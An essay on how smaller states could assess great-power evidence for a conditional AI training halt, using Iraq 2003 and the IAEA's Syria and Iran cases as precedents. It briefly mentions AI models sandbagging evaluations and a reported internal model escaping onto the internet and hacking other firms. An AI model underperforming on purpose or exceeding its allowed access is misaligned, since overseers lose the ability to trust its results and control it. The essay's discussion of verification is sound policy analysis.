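# How states without intelligence services or AI laboratories can judge great-power evidence about AI

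## What a halt finding would rest on and who could check it

A conditional halt is an agreement between states to stop some kinds of AI training if and only if a stated condition comes true. The condition might be that a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help, or that AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. The trigger finding is the formal judgement that the condition holds, and training continues as before until the parties make it.

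The phrase comes from proposals such as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Other designs start with a restriction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and relaxes the cap once a condition is met. Such designs also need a finding, but they need it to relax the restriction.

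The evidence for any such finding would come from very few countries. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) note in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the strongest models are American, and that much of the money, chips and leading research talent is in the United States or China. These two countries and a handful of allies would be the source states, which supply the evidence. Most other governments would be dependent states, which would have to vote on a finding or obey it without the means to make it themselves.

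### What exists in December 2026

No conditional halt appears to be in force. The United States and China, whose signatures would matter most, have agreed on far less. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, public statements still did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

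Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), mentions no specific safety mechanism. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders agreed a human should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the meeting's most definite result, but it has no bearing on how AI is trained.

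On 6 December Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, still described a global, verifiable pause as something to try for. He put the chances at "very low", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Amodei is unlikely to have written that if states had already signed a halt agreement, or at least one that included China. Smaller states could have signed one among themselves, but they would have had little frontier training to halt.

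### Testing the model

The most direct evidence for a halt finding would be a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. To repeat the test, an outsider needs the model, the questions, enough computing power to run them, and people who know how to get the model's best performance.

Getting access to the model is often the hard part of repeating a test. A university with a decent budget can rerun a test on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. For a closed model, it needs the developer's consent, and perhaps that of the developer's government. Winter-Levy recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos, less than two weeks after the company had announced wider access for fifteen partner countries. Testers also often keep their questions secret so that developers cannot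 train models on them, which makes the scores more accurate but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

A state that wanted to avoid a halt could hand over a weaker version of its model for testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the race to superhuman AI, describes a possible remedy in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. The test would run inside a sealed area of the chip, which would confirm that the code and parameters match those in training or in use. MIRI adds that today's chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

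Suppose all of this works. The score still needs interpreting, and here the difficulty falls on the side that matters for a halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a point from the researcher Luca Righetti: a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that danger, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A trigger finding would rest on passes, so it would rest on the weaker of the two inferences. (The stronger one has its own hole, since a model may underperform on purpose. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list this "sandbagging" among the open problems of evaluation.)

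Righetti proposes building tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public beyond dispute. Miotti and Wasil, whom the same review discusses, would instead reverse the burden of proof by making developers supply affirmative evidence that a model is safe. A dependent state that cannot test models will be under pressure to take the accuser's word if the accuser must prove danger. Requiring the developer to prove safety would at least let that state reject the evidence as insufficient, though it would be no better equipped to judge it.

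### Reading the developer's records

Some conditions would hardly show up in a test of a finished model. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "if-then" thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing one would prompt developers to shift staff and computing power from the riskiest automated work to safety research and practical applications. That is milder than a halt, but it requires the same sort of finding, and the evidence is in company files: how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, how often a person reviews the work delegated to it, and how far the models used internally are ahead of those on sale.

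The law makes developers disclose very little of this. California and New York require them to publish their risk management frameworks. According to IFP, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would add periodic reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, but developers would submit these confidentially to the US Department of Commerce. The government of Kenya or Chile would see them only if the US government chose to share them.

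A developer's summary of its own records is only a claim. To check it, an outsider needs the original logs and some way of catching false ones. MIRI suggests that data centres log what their chips do, and that verifiers rerun a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. Whistleblowers and interviews with insiders could fill some gaps. Rerunning the work, however, may expose the code, parameters and training data, which developers guard most closely. To avoid this, IFP describes an AI "inspector" that would read the secret material, report only the minimum, such as that nobody has breached the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these tools is mature. IFP optimistically counts barely 50 people in the world working on the technical side of AI verification.

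The proposals' tools were designed to catch a state that cheats during a halt. Using them for a trigger finding would also require states to open their data centres and logs before any halt began, while the training in question was still lawful. The proposals mostly do not address this problem.

### Finding what nobody has declared

Tests and logs help only if someone knows that the project exists. Evidence of a secret project would come from intelligence. IFP wants American agencies to learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of computing power and how they use it, using satellite images, infrared sensing, intercepted communications, informants and accounting of chip sales. It compares this to how American intelligence tracks fissile material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, sensors and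 intercepts its national technical means.

Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing or power supply, but cannot reliably show in detail what computations it is running. They conclude that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of one large model over many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. If that proves right, a search for very large buildings will miss some of this training.

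A dependent state can use a commercial satellite photograph to confirm that a large building with a large power supply stands where the source state says it does, but not to determine whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. For that, it would need inspectors on the site or access to the intercept or informant behind the claim. A source state that hands over an intercept risks losing the means of getting the next one. MIRI thinks physical inspections could begin almost immediately with present technology, but they require the consent of the inspected state, and a state with a secret project has strong reason to refuse.

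### Collection, testing and analysis

Checking therefore draws on three capacities, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another. Collection means obtaining information that someone wants to hide. Testing means measuring what a model can do. Analysis means judging what the information and test results show, including how far to trust whoever supplied them.

The United States has the world's largest intelligence apparatus, but the think tank IFP says the government lacks the institutions to keep up with technical progress at American companies. IFP wants a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. It also wants the intelligence agencies to bring in private AI specialists to help the agencies better understand what they collect.

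New Zealand receives signals intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but it was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in November 2024. Singapore was a founding member and its institute tests models, but the country has far less ability than the Five Eyes to find a hidden data centre. Britain has both capabilities, but its AI Security Institute can examine a closed American model only with consent.

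Analysis is the easiest part for a small country to do itself. Sweden has no frontier AI developer, but someone who works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues. A small country can hire a few people who understand evaluations and know how intelligence goes wrong far sooner than it can build satellites or a frontier laboratory. But those people will mostly be working from reports by other states with an interest in the outcome.

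### How far to believe an interested source

There is a standard rule for this, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if the claim is false)

Suppose one state reports that a rival's laboratory has crossed the agreed threshold. Before the report, a second state put the probability of a crossing at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. It believes the source state would report a crossing with 90% probability if there had been one, and with 30% probability if there had not, whether from honest error or because a halt would suit it. The report is three times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. This more than doubles the second state's estimate, but most governments would not stop an industry on a 25%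 probability.

Lowering the false-report rate to 5%, with everything else unchanged, makes the report eighteen times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 18 to 9, and belief rises to 67%. This can happen even if the evidence in the dossier is word for word the same, because the reader now thinks the source would be less likely to make the report if the claim were false.

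A source's interest can also make its report more credible, when the report goes against that interest. Suppose a government that would rather not halt would admit that one of its own companies had crossed the threshold only 20% of the time if this were true, and 1% of the time if it were false. An admission would then raise the estimated probability of a crossing from 10% to about 69%. Silence would lower it only to about 8%, because such a government would usually stay silent either way.

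Suppose a second state announces the same finding, with the same 90% and 30%. If it reached its conclusion separately, so that its errors are independent of the first state's, the odds triple again and belief rises to 50%. If it was repeating what the first state told it, its report adds nothing and belief should stay at 25%. Intelligence analysts use the term circular reporting for the mistake of counting one original source as several because it arrives by several routes. A reader who cannot tell which case applies and thinks them equally likely should end up at about 33%.

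A dependent state can guard against this without an intelligence service of its own by asking each ally where its information came from. Allies may decline to answer, and sometimes they do not know.

All of these rates are invented. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to estimate how often a particular government, given its interests, would make such a report if it were false. The Security Council's members faced this problem in February 2003, when the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his government's evidence on Iraqi weapons.

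## Iraq 2003: the Security Council and the allies that borrowed intelligence

Powell spoke on 5 February 2003. Three months earlier, the Council had unanimously passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last opportunity to abandon its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and threatened "serious consequences" if it did not. Inspectors returned in late November after almost four years away. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. The Council had to judge whether Iraq had wasted its opportunity, much as the parties to a conditional halt would have to judge whether a laboratory had crossed the threshold.

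Five members of the Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) are permanent and can veto a resolution. The other ten serve two-year terms. In 2003 they were Angola, Bulgaria, Cameroon, Chile, Germany, Guinea, Mexico, Pakistan, Spain and Syria. Most of them had little or no means of collecting intelligence in Iraq, but each had a vote, and a resolution needs nine votes to pass.

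### What Powell showed

Powell spoke for about 90 minutes. He played three recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and drawings, and described what informants had told American and foreign services. Readers can use the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003) to work out how much of this a delegation without an intelligence service could have checked during the meeting.

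The recordings were the easiest part to check, because an English translation ran on a screen. In the second one, an officer at headquarters reminds an officer in the field of a message telling him "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" for forbidden ammunition. When Powell went over the call a moment later, he said headquarters had ordered the officer to "clear out all of the areas" and to "make sure there is nothing there". Neither phrase is in the translation. Ten days before the call, Iraq had promised the inspectors that it would search for more empty chemical warheads like the twelve they had just found, so an order to inspect scrap areas fits an honest search as well as a cover-up. The officer also told his subordinate to destroy the message afterwards, which is harder to explain innocently. A careful reader could have spotted the difference between Powell's account and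 the translation without secret information, but no member of the Council mentioned it that day.

The photographs were harder to interpret. Powell admitted that the average person would struggle with them, as he did, and said he would explain what his government's specialists saw. In one picture of an ammunition depot at Taji, they identified four bunkers as holding chemical munitions because of a security post and a decontamination truck. In another, from 22 December, the truck had gone and UN vehicles were arriving. The Council's members could see a truck, but had to take it on trust that it was a decontamination truck and that Iraq had moved it because the inspectors were coming. Blix told the Council on 14 February that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

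Some of the most alarming figures came from gaps in old records. Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, but earlier UN inspectors had estimated that it could have produced 25,000. The gap did not prove that Iraq still had weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, Blix reminded Tony Blair of this the day after Powell's speech and said it would be odd to go to war over something that might turn out to be very little.

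Powell also treated the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign of how well Iraq hid them. He said Iraq had cleaned out the bunkers before inspectors arrived and had designed its chemical plants to look innocent even to experts. He had some reason to think so, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years in the 1990s. But if inspectors would find nothing whether the weapons were perfectly hidden or didn't exist, finding nothing is not evidence for either. The argument also weakens as inspections add up, especially at sites the accusers picked. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, told the Council that inspectors had made 575 visits to 321 sites, beginning with those that Bush, Blair and the CIA had named the previous autumn, and had found none of the allegations true. Aldouri had a stake in the outcome, but Blix was in the room and knew the figures. A government that attributes a model's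 low test scores to sandbagging is making Powell's argument, and testers will need some equivalent of those repeated visits to answer it.

### How the elected members replied

The other members replied immediately and had seven minutes each, so they had probably written most of their statements beforehand. The two inspectors, Blix and ElBaradei, did not speak. The chairman, Joschka Fischer of Germany, invited members to put any questions to them over lunch.

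Spain and Bulgaria accepted the evidence. Solomon Passy of Bulgaria said it proved that Iraq was in breach of the Council's resolutions, and Ana Palacio of Spain said it pointed to the existence of weapons. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, which diplomats came to call the undecided six, responded politely and more cautiously.

Angola's deputy foreign minister, Georges Chikoti, gave Powell's information the strongest endorsement, calling it compelling, but he still wanted inspections to continue. François-Xavier Ngoubeyou of Cameroon found it troubling and asked for time for the inspectors to study and verify it. Luis Ernesto Derbez of Mexico called it useful, particularly to the inspectors. Soledad Alvear of Chile agreed that Iraq was defying the Council, but described Powell's claims as accusations that Iraq urgently had to answer. Guinea's representative promised to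 send the statement home for "a proper evaluation". Khurshid Kasuri of Pakistan wanted to wait for the inspectors' conclusions, "positive or negative", because resolution 1441 made their report the basis for the Council's judgement.

None of the six said Iraq had no weapons. They agreed that it was cooperating too little, and several listed what was missing, such as private interviews with scientists and flights by American U-2 surveillance aircraft. The United Nations press summary of the meeting, *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003), notes that several states suspected Iraq of hiding things but still urged more time. The six disagreed with Powell about who should determine whether the suspicion was correct. Inspectors could visit sites and take samples, which the six could not do. UNMOVIC and the IAEA had not yet reached a conclusion after two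 months of work, and if Powell's information was good, it would show them where to look.

The six also feared a war. Chikoti reminded the Council that more than two million people had died in Angola's own war. A government that dreads the war the evidence is meant to justify will naturally ask for more evidence, and this is hard to tell apart from doubt about the evidence. A lack of spies doesn't explain the answers either. France had a large intelligence service and told the Council that it had its own evidence about nerve agent and anthrax. It still proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors and setting up a centre to pass them members' intelligence as it came in. Bulgaria, with far fewer resources, sided with Washington.

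### The aluminium tubes

The American claim about the tubes was the easiest to test, because the tubes were physical objects. The United States had intercepted several batches on their way to Baghdad. Powell said that Iraq had tried to buy such tubes from eleven countries, and that most American experts thought they were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He admitted that other experts thought they were casings for ordinary rockets, but he argued that the tubes had finer tolerances than American rockets need and that the specifications became stricter from batch to batch.

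Powell said that "most" experts agreed, but he did not say who the doubters were. They included specialists at the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories had more expertise in centrifuges than any other part of the government. A delegate could have asked which experts disagreed and what they worked on.

The IAEA could visit the rocket factory, read the design and purchasing papers and question the engineers. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* sets out the conclusions the agency had reached by 4 March, as the British mission in Vienna reported them to London. The agency concluded that Iraq had imported the tubes illegally, but not for centrifuges, and had satisfactorily explained their fine tolerances. It also concluded that Iraq was in no position to build a centrifuge, especially without foreign help, and that nothing linked Iraq's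 magnets, another of Powell's exhibits, to a secret nuclear programme.

On 5 March Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, told Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, that Britain was looking for ways to discount ElBaradei's decision to close the nuclear file. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the tubes were for rockets and that the country had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

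### The Niger documents

Powell did not mention uranium from Niger, although President Bush had said in his State of the Union address a week earlier that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. Part of the story rested on papers that purported to record a sale by Niger. They had surfaced in Italy, and an Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The United States did not pass them to the IAEA until February 2003.

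The IAEA needed no secrets to test the documents. It compared the letters with genuine correspondence and looked up the supposed signatories, partly with an ordinary internet search engine. One letter from 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The American government, with far greater resources, had had them for about four months. A foreign ministry with copies of the documents and a few good researchers could probably have done the IAEA's work in a week.

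Britain stood by the claim that Iraq had sought uranium abroad even after the documents were found to be forged. It said that it had separate intelligence, which it could not show to the IAEA because it came from another country's service. In 2004, a British review under Lord Butler judged that the British statements were well founded, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Outsiders could test the forged documents once they were handed over, but Britain has never published the separate intelligence, so outsiders cannot settle this disagreement.

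### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The mobile laboratories were perhaps the most frightening part of the speech, and the hardest to check. Powell said Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, on perhaps 18 trucks, and asked how long the inspectors would need to find even one. He cited four sources. An Iraqi chemical engineer said he had supervised one of the factories and had been on site in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. Powell said this account was corroborated by an Iraqi civil engineer, another person "in a position to know" and an Iraqi major who had defected.

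The chemical engineer was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, codenamed Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany in 1999, and the German foreign intelligence service questioned him there but would not let American officers do so. It sent summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned them into almost a hundred separate reports. An analyst in Washington who looked up mobile laboratories would have found many reports, nearly all of them based on this one man's account.

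The other three sources added less than Powell suggested. Even in his account, only Curveball supplied details of how production worked. The major described mobile research laboratories, which Powell presented as existing in addition to the factories, so the major did not confirm Curveball's claims about the factories. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also warned in May 2002 that the major was making things up, but the people who checked the speech missed the warning. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that virtually all American information on the mobile factories came from Curveball. At the rates in the earlier worked example, four independent sources would have raised a 10% suspicion to 90%, but one source would have raised it only to 25%.

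Powell then showed drawings of the trucks. Illustrators had based them on the sources' descriptions, so they added no evidence, though they appeared to. He called the descriptions "extremely accurate", but nobody had a truck to check them against.

Something similar may have happened in the chamber. Germany's Fischer said that Powell's findings partly coincided with information Germany had, and mentioned a close exchange of information, but he did not say which findings he meant. If he meant the trucks, his agreement was worthless as confirmation, because both governments were relying on the same man, Curveball. A listener from Angola or Pakistan would have heard a well-known critic of the war support part of the American case. If a delegate had asked Fischer for his source, he might not have answered. German intelligence officers had privately told the CIA that they could not verify Curveball's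 story, and the German government may not have wanted to repeat that in New York.

UNMOVIC could check parts of the story about the trucks, but it could not prove that no such truck existed anywhere in Iraq. Three days after the speech, inspectors visited the site near Baghdad where Curveball said he had worked and found a wall across the route his trucks would have taken. By March they had found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no weapons factories. After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers that the CIA at first described as mobile factories. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were for making hydrogen for weather balloons. It found no mobile weapons factories and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2011 al-Janabi, the man known as Curveball, told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to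 help bring down Saddam Hussein.

### The search for nine votes

Blair wanted a second resolution before going to war, largely because he needed one to win Parliament's support. He could count on four votes, those of Britain, the United States, Spain and Bulgaria. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador to the UN, told the Iraq Inquiry that he never reported more than four as sure. France, Russia, Germany, China and Syria could not be won over, so the resolution depended on the six countries that had asked for the inspections to continue.

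Britain tried to win over Mexico and Chile partly with intelligence. On 1 and 2 March Manning visited Mexico City and Santiago with John Scarlett, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Scarlett told President Vicente Fox of Mexico that Britain had sources of proven reliability, some of them inside Iraq, and that even on conservative estimates Iraq still had enough material for thousands of shells. He said Britain's allies, including the Europeans, did not seriously disagree. In Santiago, answering a question from President Ricardo Lagos, he said the French assessment was similar except on details such as how far Iraq could turn its agents into usable weapons. The comparison was useful, but similar assessments prove little when the intelligence services share information.

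In the Iraq Inquiry's account of his briefings, Scarlett expressed no doubts. Yet by late February officials were less confident about the sites Britain was still suggesting UNMOVIC search than about some earlier ones.

Neither president could test what Scarlett told them. Both were drawn instead to benchmarks, a short list of things Iraq would have to do by a set date. Lagos told Blair that this looked better than going to war over a few missiles. Benchmarks made sense for a dependent state because they replaced a claim about hidden weapons with events that inspectors could watch and report.

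Baroness Amos, a Foreign Office minister, went to Angola, Cameroon and Guinea, also with intelligence to share. She came back believing that Britain had won the argument, but none of the three presidents would promise a vote. They would much rather abstain than choose between the United States and Britain on one side and France on the other. Amos warned that press stories about "inducements" made it harder for them to support Britain. At the British cabinet meeting on 6 March, somebody complained of political arm-twisting by some members of the Council. Chilean officials resented the situation and thought it unfair that the permanent members were leaving their own quarrel for the elected members to decide.

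On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote no "whatever the circumstances". Blair and his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, later told the Inquiry that they had come close to nine votes, and that they would have had a much better chance with Chile and Mexico if Chirac had been less emphatic. Greenstock, who was counting votes, put the odds of getting nine at between a quarter and a third from the start. By his account, each of the six indicated at some point in February that it might vote yes, then backed off when it saw that the others were not following. Blair and Straw had more reason than Greenstock to blame France, but he agreed that Chirac had done damage, because the six saw little point in upsetting their voters for a resolution that France would veto. Greenstock also thought, with hindsight, that most members would have opposed force on almost any timetable unless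 the inspectors had found an active chemical or biological weapon. If he was right, no briefing from London or Washington could have substituted for such a find.

On 13 March the Latin American members strongly opposed a British list of tests for Iraq. The next day President Lagos of Chile proposed his own plan, with five conditions, a deadline of at most three weeks, a report from the inspectors, and a decision by the Council. The American, British and Spanish ambassadors had already agreed that leaving the decision to another Council meeting was "completely unacceptable", and the plan soon failed. Greenstock, the British ambassador, blamed a leaked text and Lagos's haste in announcing it, which alerted the Americans, "who then put on great pressure to kill it". A Chilean official told the British mission that Chile had come under more pressure over this plan than it ever had to support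 the resolution on Iraq. Although Washington was able to block a small state's test, it never secured a fifth certain vote for its own finding.

The sponsors abandoned the resolution on 17 March, and the war began within three days. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that diplomacy had not yet run its course. Britain relied instead on resolution 1441, which, as Greenstock had told other ambassadors, was deliberately ambiguous about whether the Council or individual states would judge Iraq's compliance. On 15 March Blair's office told the attorney general that it was the prime minister's "unequivocal view" that Iraq was in further breach. The Inquiry found that Blair had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence for this. A halt agreement that left it similarly unclear who judges compliance would allow a powerful party to make the trigger finding by itself.

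### The Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch government gave the war political support. A commission under Willibrord Davids, a retired Supreme Court judge, later examined how the government reached that decision. The commission reported on 12 January 2010 that the government could not reasonably have read resolution 1441 as permitting individual states to use force (DW, *Dutch Iraq inquiry*, 2010).

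The two Dutch intelligence services had very little information of their own about Iraqi weapons and relied heavily on reports from the United States, Britain and the UN inspectors. Even so, according to Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry*, they were much more reserved than ministers were in parliament. The military service in particular wrote more nuanced assessments than other countries were publishing. These nuances did not reach parliament. The commission's explanation, quoted in DutchNews' *No legal basis for Iraq war, says report* (2010), was that ministers and their departments had picked out statements "consistent with the stance already adopted".

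The foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, reportedly drew up that stance before most of the evidence appeared, in a 45-minute meeting with civil servants in August 2002. This was almost three months before resolution 1441 and nearly six before Powell's speech. It is encouraging that a small country's services read borrowed intelligence critically, with inspectors' reports to compare it against, but their ministers picked out the parts that supported their stance. When Davids reported, the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, appeared to dismiss most of the findings, which almost caused a cabinet crisis. His government's formal response a month later was humbler, judging by the DutchNews headline *Cabinet admits Iraq war mistakes* (2010).

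Australia went further than the Netherlands and sent troops. A parliamentary committee under David Jull published its inquiry in March 2004. Australia had two bodies that assessed foreign intelligence on Iraq: the Office of National Assessments, which served the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation. Both worked mostly from American and British material but read it differently. The defence analysts stayed sceptical. The Office of National Assessments was also cautious until mid-September 2002, when its judgements suddenly became firmer, at about the time the government asked it for material for speeches.

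The committee credited Australian ministers with using more moderate language than American and British leaders. But ministers had argued that Iraq had large quantities of weapons and posed a grave threat, and the committee did not find that view in the two agencies' assessments as a whole. Later in 2004, a second inquiry, by the former diplomat Philip Flood, found no evidence that ministers had pressured the analysts. Flood called the intelligence thin and ambiguous. He concluded that Australia had shared in its allies' failure, though the defence analysts had been more cautious than those at the other agency.

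Local analysts in both countries were thus more careful than their ministers, at least part of the time, but they were not right about Iraq. Like nearly every service, the Australian defence analysts thought Iraq probably still had some weapons. People who see only other countries' reports can work out that these fall short of proof, but somebody had to go to Iraq and look to discover that the accusation was false.

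### Trust after Iraq

It is hard to measure how much Iraq damaged trust in American intelligence. In early 2004 the Pew Research Center surveyed nine countries, and large majorities in France and Germany said the war had left them less confident that the United States was trustworthy. Respondents were judging the country and its war, and may not have been thinking about its intelligence agencies. American officials did notice the problem. When Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, brought intelligence about Russian plans to the Security Council in February 2022, he acknowledged that some listeners were recalling earlier intelligence that had proved wrong.

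A vote in the British House of Commons is more direct evidence. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying nerve agent killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and Britain considered joining an American strike on the Syrian government. The Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and Downing Street published a letter from the committee's chairman saying so. On 29 August the prime minister, David Cameron, told the Commons that Iraq had poisoned the well of public opinion, and admitted that nobody could be 100% certain who had carried out the attack. The Labour opposition proposed an amendment that demanded "compelling evidence" and a chance for UN inspectors to report to the Security Council first, which is close to what Cameroon and Pakistan had wanted in 2003. The Commons rejected the amendment, and then rejected the British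 government's motion by 285 votes to 272.

Many members had other reasons to oppose a new war in the Middle East, so the vote does not measure how many disbelieved the intelligence. Still, the prime minister named Iraq as an obstacle when he asked for their support, and the main opposition party made its support conditional on better evidence. The inspectors reported on 16 September that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had hit Ghouta, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

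## Syria and Iran: foreign intelligence before the nuclear agency's board

The IAEA exposed the Niger forgeries within weeks, but it could not start until the American government gave it the papers. It has often needed such help. Diplomats use the term "third-party information" for what one state tells an international body about another. Until 1991 the agency's inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. Then Iraq turned out to have hidden a weapons programme from them, and Hans Blix, the agency's head at the time, asked its members for broader powers.

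### From a tip to a vote

*IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), written by two diplomats at Russia's mission in Vienna in a personal capacity, recounts what followed. In December 1991 Blix told the agency's Board of Governors that the agency would be a "paper tiger" if it relied only on what officials in Baghdad said. He wanted to accept information from any source, including intelligence services, though he granted that states might have ulterior reasons for supplying it. Two specialists would sift the information and report directly to him. Western governments agreed, but many developing countries objected. In February 1992 the Board compromised by confirming that the agency could seek additional information and check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The Board did not take up Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew, so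 each government still decides what to tell the agency and when.

The agency's staff compare a tip with the accused state's declarations, earlier inspections, satellite images and open sources. If the tip seems credible, they ask the state to explain. They may then ask to visit the site and take samples. The agency first described its procedures for third-party information in 2014, though only in general terms. It said that staff treat such information critically and look for corroboration.

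The director general then reports to the Board, which has 35 member states. The outgoing Board picks 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. A simple majority of those voting can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The members normally base their votes on the director general's report, which describes the intelligence but does not reproduce it. The 2011 report on Syria credits some images to "two Member States" without naming them. A delegate from Peru or Kenya could not tell from this whether the two states had worked separately.

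### Syria: nine months late

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Israel and the United States believed it was a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, but neither had told the IAEA. According to *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs 2011), they feared that the agency would raise the matter with Syria, which could then prevent an attack by declaring the reactor. The United States briefed the agency only in April 2008, long after Syria had removed equipment and demolished and buried what was left of the building.

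Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that their samples still contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles, which the agency thought improbable given the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite and steel were weaker evidence, because the graphite specks were too small to test for the purity a reactor needs and the steel could have had ordinary uses.

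Much of the remaining case required satellite pictures and an engineer but no informant. Syria said that pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. But before the bombing, the pumps had no connection to that plant. Pipes ran from the river to the building and back to the river downstream, as a reactor's cooling system would require. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new one to the treatment plant. The agency also checked the pictures from the two member states against a radar image of the ruins that it bought itself, as a small government could afford to do, and found them consistent within the limits of the radar image's resolution.

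The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It declined to judge three other sites that its informants had linked to the building, because it did not know enough about them. This restraint makes its main conclusion more credible, since an agency that simply passed on American intelligence would probably have endorsed all four claims.

Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* reports that on 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent, to report Syria to the Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's *Divided IAEA sends Syria to UN Security Council* reports that some doubters argued that whatever had stood at Dair Alzour was gone and threatened nobody, so they were not necessarily disputing the evidence. Russia's ambassador called the resolution "untimely and not objective". The Security Council took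 no action.

The 17 were right. After Bashar al-Assad fell, the new Syrian government let inspectors return, and in August 2026 they visited Dair Alzour and a second location that Syria had identified. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been almost complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)). Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming the old ones, but they are unlikely to have made 55 tons of fuel rods as false evidence. The confirmation came 15 years after the Board's vote and required a change of government.

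### Iran: papers the agency could not hand over

In 2005 the United States gave the IAEA a set of documents, reportedly from a laptop, about Iranian work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. The agency called this work the "alleged studies" because it could not vouch for the documents. In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to settle their open questions, and Iran promised to give its assessment of the documents once it received them.

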